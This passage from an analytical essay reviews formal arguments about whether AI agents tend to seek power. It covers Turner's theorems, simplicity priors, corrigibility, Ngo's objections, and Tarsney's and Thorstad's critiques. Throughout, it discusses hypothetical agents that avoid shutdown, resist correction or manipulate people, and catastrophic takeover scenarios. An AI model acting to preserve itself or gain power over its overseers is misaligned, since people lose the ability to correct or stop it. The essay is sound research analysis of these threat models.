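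Shah accepted this but made a weaker claim, that the bound would still show survival to be at worst a little less probable than death. He expected the true figure to be higher. Ofer answered that $c$ is not small either. To find the right swaps, the program has to contain a description of the whole environment and a test of which permutations meet the theorem's conditions. Ofer thought this would take far more than 100 bits even for a very simple environment, which would shrink the guaranteed weight by a factor of more than $2^{100}$. The partners might still have more weight than that, but the argument doesn't prove it. Shah retracted the claim, though he still thought it likely that something similar holds in practice, with weaker support and probably a weaker effect.

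A toy code shows how far the ratio can fall. Consider only goals that give 1 to a single history and 0 to all the others, and compare flipping pixel 1 first with flipping pixel 2 first. Suppose the program for the frozen history takes 10 bits, and a program that lists a surviving agent's 49 later flips takes 10 bits plus two for each flip, or 108 in all. Each of the $2^{98}$ histories that begin with pixel 2 then has a weight of $2^{-108}$. Together they weigh $2^{-10}$, the same as the frozen history, so the majority of $3\times10^{29}$ to one becomes an even split.

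Patterns shift the odds back towards survival, because "flip pixel 2 every time" and "alternate between pixels 2 and 3" also have short programs. But if the code needs 15 bits instead of 10 before it can start listing flips, survival starts at a 32-to-one disadvantage. The answer therefore depends on the programming language and on how many short patterns a surviving agent can produce. Most simple goals don't single out one history anyway. A goal such as "pixel 3 is black at the end" also has a short program, and the agent has to survive to achieve it.

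### Short programs for any sequence of actions

Turner also replied to Ofer with a different argument, which concerns only utilities over action-observation histories. Consider a utility function that gives 1 if the agent takes a certain action at a certain step after a certain history, and 0 otherwise. Its program is reasonably short, and we can write a similar one for every action and every step. Turner concluded that a simplicity prior would change the numbers for action-observation histories but not the basic result that they favour no particular action.

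In the four-button environment, a program needs two bits to name any one button. Rewarding a particular sequence of 50 presses therefore takes about 100 bits, whereas an arbitrary utility function consists of $4^{50}$ separate numbers. So a relatively short program can reward any behaviour.

This does not show that the total weights are equal. A simplicity prior also gives more weight to functions that ignore the buttons, and many of these favour survival. Turner's exchange of buttons 1 and 2 still maps each function to a partner in the class, but the partner of a function that ignores the buttons needs extra code to work out which image would have appeared after the other button. If that code takes 20 bits and there is no shortcut, the partner has about a millionth of the weight.

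Turner had suggested in an earlier discussion that if simpler computable utility functions are given more weight, those that favour seeking power might hold most of the total weight. This is in tension with his reply to Ofer, and he proved neither claim. He has mentioned a result about simplicity priors over state-based rewards, but he called it somewhat weak, and it does not cover histories.

### Utilities over whole policies

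Some goals depend on information that no history contains. For example, whether people control a machine depends on what it would do if they tried to stop it. If nobody ever presses the stop button, an obedient robot and a defiant one can produce the same action-observation history. A commenter on a later post by Turner about corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off) therefore considered assigning utilities to policies.

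The commenter thought this class was far too broad to favour anything, and a count of policies supports that view. In the three-step pixel environment, a policy chooses one of four buttons at the start, after each of the four possible first presses, and after each of the 16 possible pairs of presses. That is 21 choices, so there are $4^{21}$ policies, or about 4.4 trillion, and exactly a quarter of them begin with each button.

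This equality holds in more cases than the one for action-observation histories. It holds when shutdown ends the record, because a policy that begins with button 1 still specifies what the agent would have done after button 2. It also holds when only living agents see the lamp, because utility is now assigned to the policy, whatever colour the lamp turns out to be. The preference for survival returns only if we treat policies as the same when they differ only in situations that never arise. Then, when shutdown ends the record, one policy begins with button 1 and 16 begin with button 2. But ignoring those differences also loses what the commenter wanted to capture.

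The commenter still expected some utilities over policies to favour keeping options open, specifically those that produce "smart" or "powerful" behaviour from simple rules. Turner agreed that some must, because any utility over states or observation histories can be rewritten as a utility over policies. He found the appeal to powerful behaviour less convincing, because he thought such behaviour was nearly equivalent to keeping options open, which it was meant to explain.

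The commenter then proposed writing such utilities as $u(\pi)=r(f(\pi))$, where $f$ extracts the features of a policy $\pi$ that matter and $r$ assigns them a value. Perhaps the vast majority of policies lead to similar features, while a small set of power-seeking policies lead to a far wider range. Most choices of $r$ would then favour a policy from the small set. The pixel environment loosely fits this pattern if $f$ is the observation history. All $4^{20}$ policies that begin with button 1 lead to the frozen history, while the $4^{20}$ that begin with button 2 lead to 16 different histories. The commenter tried to argue for the general pattern by splitting a policy's parameters into two parts, but soon acknowledged that the argument did not work as written.

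Turner pointed to a simpler device, which adapts the forbidden-button utilities discussed earlier so that the forbidden action is disabling correction. He called it hacky. It rules out one bad action regardless of what people could have done, it gives the agent no reason to seek correction, and manipulating people can still tie for the highest utility.

### Ngo's objection to optimal policies

Before the August 2021 post, Turner had discussed a related question with Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, who doubted that "most" utility functions make agents pursue the usual convergent goals. Ngo imagined a simple machine that takes a random action every so often. Any simple utility function will eventually fail to explain one of those actions, so a function that fits the machine's behaviour has to keep getting more complex for as long as the machine runs. Simple machines can therefore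 need very complicated utility functions, so a prior that favours simple machines differs from one that favours simple utility functions.

Another commenter said that this depends on what the utility function takes as input. If each random action were labeled as random, a short function could count the labels. Ngo replied that every possible way of choosing actions, such as following moral rules or going in alphabetical order, would need its own label. He thought it would then be better to reason directly about the ways of choosing instead of using utility functions.

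Turner shared Ngo's intuition that utilities sampled uniformly over whole histories of the universe might not favour keeping options open. He defended the claim for reward functions, which have more structure. They usually add up over time, so an agent that has found a way to earn points can go on using it, and has a reason to protect itself. They also depend on what the agent observes from its own position. (He did not think that rewarding observations would get much work done. An agent meant to clean a warehouse would probably just stare at a wall that happened to score well. Such an agent would still need its camera to keep running.)

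Ngo answered that much depends on how the agent develops. If someone trains a highly intelligent system that has no goals yet on a random reward function, it will probably come to pursue the usual convergent goals. If they start instead with a randomly initialised network, it will probably get stuck early on some crude behaviour that earns a little reward, and never form anything like a goal.

He also thought it was a mistake to study optimal policies at all. If our neurons were arranged optimally for reproduction, we would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but we can't learn anything from that about how people behave. Similarly, he knew almost nothing about optimal play in StarCraft, but he could confidently say that AlphaStar, a program that plays the game, would not take over the world.

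Turner replied that optimal behaviour is a simplified first case, and that it can at least show what a very capable agent won't do. He couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he could predict that Kasparov would not let himself be checkmated in two moves. If most goals are easier to achieve by avoiding shutdown, and we can see this, a superintelligent agent can see it too.

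The analogy works if we already know what the agent is trying to do, as we do with Kasparov. Ngo's last point was that we may not know this about trained networks, because the goals they learn could differ greatly from the reward functions used to train them. If training easily produces agents that follow rules and rarely produces ones that plan towards consequences, agents trained on almost any reward function might do well without learning to value survival or resources. Turner accepted that this was an important part of the story, but remained highly sceptical that the theory made people reason worse. He later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been right about optimal policies and that failing to listen had been a serious error.

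### Turner's verdict on his own post

In May 2023, Turner placed a similar note at the top of the August 2021 post. He still thought the post was beautiful and "correct in its narrow technical claims", but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed a later essay in which he argues that reward is not what a trained system optimises for.

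His reason was that a reward function shapes a network during training, but the trained network need not represent reward or aim for it. Each thing the network does in training is scored with a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make whatever led to high numbers more likely. The post had treated the reward function as the agent's utility function, and Turner now thought this confused two different kinds of object. An experiment that David Thorstad describes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* shows that an agent can come to value something other than what it was rewarded for. Researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys. It learned to value the keys as well, and when they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected those and ignored the chests.

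This removes the most obvious way of applying the counts, in which a designer writes down a reward function and we count its permuted versions. It doesn't affect the counts themselves, which concern whatever an agent actually maximises. In the note he added to the exchange with Ngo, Turner suggested that the theorems may instead be informative about utilities inside an agent, which the agent uses to compare plans described in its own concepts.

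Suppose a trained robot imagines the results of several plans, scores those results and carries out the plan with the highest score. The scoring rule is a utility function in the theorem's sense, and the outcomes are the results as the robot represents them. If it imagines five different results, one of which follows from being shut down, then 4/5 of the ways of assigning five different scores favour avoiding shutdown. The $10^{196}$ possible histories of the world are irrelevant, because the robot never considers them. If the robot's model of the world omits the fact that shutdown would stop it from acting, it may imagine as many results after shutdown as without it, and the tendency to favour avoiding shutdown disappears.

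This seems the most promising use of the history results, since one could look for their central distinction in a machine. The count for observation histories is the closer model if the robot scores only imagined results, while the count for action-observation histories is closer if it can give any score to any sequence of its own movements. But training also selects the scoring rule, and the theorems don't imply that it selects all permuted versions equally often.

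### Tarsney on what ignorance can predict

Even if we know nothing about how training selects goals, we may be able to reason from that ignorance, as Christian Tarsney tries to do in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. His agent has a utility function over the final outcomes of a decision tree. He does not require utility to be a sum of rewards, so an outcome can be a complete history.

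He represents ignorance with three conditions on the probability distribution over utility functions. Permuting the utilities must leave the probabilities unchanged, no region of possible utility functions may have probability zero, and the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. He then asks which comparisons between options hold under every distribution that meets these conditions.

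If one option offers every lottery that another offers and some further lotteries, the agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, so that the agent could always shift a little more probability from worse outcomes to better ones, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney counts free information as the first kind of gain in power, because an agent that learns something can still ignore it and act as before.

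When the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, the guarantee is weaker. The agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but extra lotteries may not make that choice more likely. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first is a relabelled copy of the lottery from going up, and the second is an extra one. Yet the agent goes up whenever it prefers the first outcome to the second and down whenever it prefers the second to the first, so the two directions are equally likely.

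Some pairs of options can't be ranked, as the earlier case of hard-to-please and easy-to-please agents showed. This is the limit Tarsney places on predictions from ignorance. It matters less for history utilities in deterministic environments, where any two first actions can be ranked by the number of histories they leave reachable, because the larger set always contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one. In the pixel environment, survival ranks above death for observation histories, and a random agent of Tarsney's kind is more likely to choose it, but the two rank equally for action-observation histories. Tarsney's limit does apply in environments with chance, as with the lamp that only living agents see. It also applies when an agent doesn't know how a deterministic world works, since such an agent also has to choose between lotteries.

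The best reply to the limit is Tarsney's own. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no maximiser prefers any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The gaps in the ranking matter little if future AI systems have a good chance of gaining such power, but they may matter a lot if those systems have many rivals, as people do.

This reply works much better for goals about how things end up than for goals about complete histories. Each step an agent takes rules out every history that began differently. After one press, the four-button agent has permanently lost three quarters of its action-observation histories, so it can no longer have absolute power over them. Tarsney allows that absolute power may be impossible if outcomes are described finely enough. The agent could still gain full control over what comes next. For utilities over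 observation histories, most versions favour gaining that control, as they favoured taking control of the webcam. For unrestricted utilities over action-observation histories, an agent with a fixed set of buttons has just as many continuations without such control, and it has no general incentive to seek power.

Tarsney also considers agents that care about their own actions, for example because they dislike seeking power. He suggests that this might leave the overall tendency in place, because if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. The pixel environment supports this if preferences about actions and preferences about observations are separate and add up. Suppose we draw a utility between 0 and 1 for each observation history in the three-step version, then add a random bonus for whichever of buttons 1 and 2 the agent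 presses first. Survival is better 94% of the time without bonuses, 80% with bonuses between 0 and 1, and 54% with bonuses between 0 and 10. Larger bonuses weaken the tendency but don't reverse it. It disappears only when utility can depend on actions and observations in any combination.

### Thorstad on catastrophic pursuit of power

In 2024, Thorstad questioned whether permutations can be used to predict what designers will choose. A tendency to keep options open is also far from a tendency to take over the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, from June 2026, argues that a case for catastrophic risk would have to show that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also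 cares about other people and the law.

Thorstad first objects that the 2021 theorem about rewards on states concerns the wrong claim. It supports the idea that agents resist shutdown, which would explain why people might fail to stop an AI system that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that AI systems would try to do so. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but Thorstad finds little argument for this conjecture.

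The much larger ratios for observation histories don't help, because they measure how often an agent prefers an option, not how much it would sacrifice for it. Suppose that in Turner's example of an image with 10,000 pixels and 50 steps, the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. An agent that loses control of half the pixels can still produce more than $10^{181}$ histories, and the best of them is almost certainly worth extremely close to 1. The agent prefers full control in all but about one in $2^{49}$ versions of its utility function. But if resisting the loss lowered its utility by even a millionth, it would accept the loss in practically every version. Death, however, leaves a single history worth 1/2 on average, so the agent would still choose to survive about 90% of the time even if avoiding death lowered its utility by 0.1. These figures depend on the uniform distribution,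 and an agent that valued a few histories vastly more than the rest could have much stronger reasons to keep control.

In a second objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, at least weakly. If defenders accept this, we could make AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland. If defenders instead say that a sensible agent would value all these states about equally, Thorstad argues that they have given up counting states.

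The same trick works for history utilities. Suppose that flipping pixel 1 first traps the agent in front of a screensaver with five settings. Over three steps, the agent can produce 25 observation histories there, compared with 16 after flipping pixel 2. If a utility function gives every history a different utility, 61% of its versions favour the screensaver. Over 50 steps, the screensaver allows about 56,000 times as many histories. Utilities over action-observation histories already have a Dreamland, because a dead agent whose presses still register has exactly as many histories as a living one.

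The best answer is to accept the second half of Thorstad's dilemma but deny that it means giving up on counting. We can count the outcomes that a goal distinguishes instead of the states in a diagram. For an agent that wants money or delivered parcels, all of Dreamland is one outcome, or close to it, so the count favours staying out. But we have to know which distinctions real goals make before we can count anything, and Thorstad reaches much the same conclusion about what such arguments need. This answer also implies that Dreamland would be a poor safety measure, because it would attract only agents whose goals depend on the differences between one dream and another.

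The third objection is that permuted goals are little help in predicting how an agent will behave. An agent acts on the values it has, and permuted values matter only if the agent could easily have had them instead. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he denies that he could easily have had these values swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more permutations that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to become a criminal.

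Turner and Tadepalli offer a partial reply, because designers sometimes do vary the parameter they use. A designer might well reward a game-playing agent for swords instead of keys, so the permuted goal is a realistic alternative, and an algorithm that explores well enough could then produce an agent that leaves the first room. This reply gets weaker as goals become more detailed. Nobody can train a system with a separate reward for each of $4^{49}$ histories, so the enormous ratios for observation histories come mostly from goals that no designer would choose and no known training process would produce. On this point, Thorstad's objection is stronger against the history results than against the theorem he was writing about.

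His own optimism needs support as well. He argues that capable systems learn enough about morality to avoid the worst goals, and reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. This answer shows that the model can predict what people would object to, but it is weak evidence of what an agent would do over a long task with real opportunities.

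Thorstad shows that these arguments fail to establish a strong claim, but the claim may still be true. As Tarsney remarks, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. But neither the permutations nor Tarsney's symmetric distributions can justify that 50% estimate, because they describe our ignorance about goals, not the process that produces those goals.
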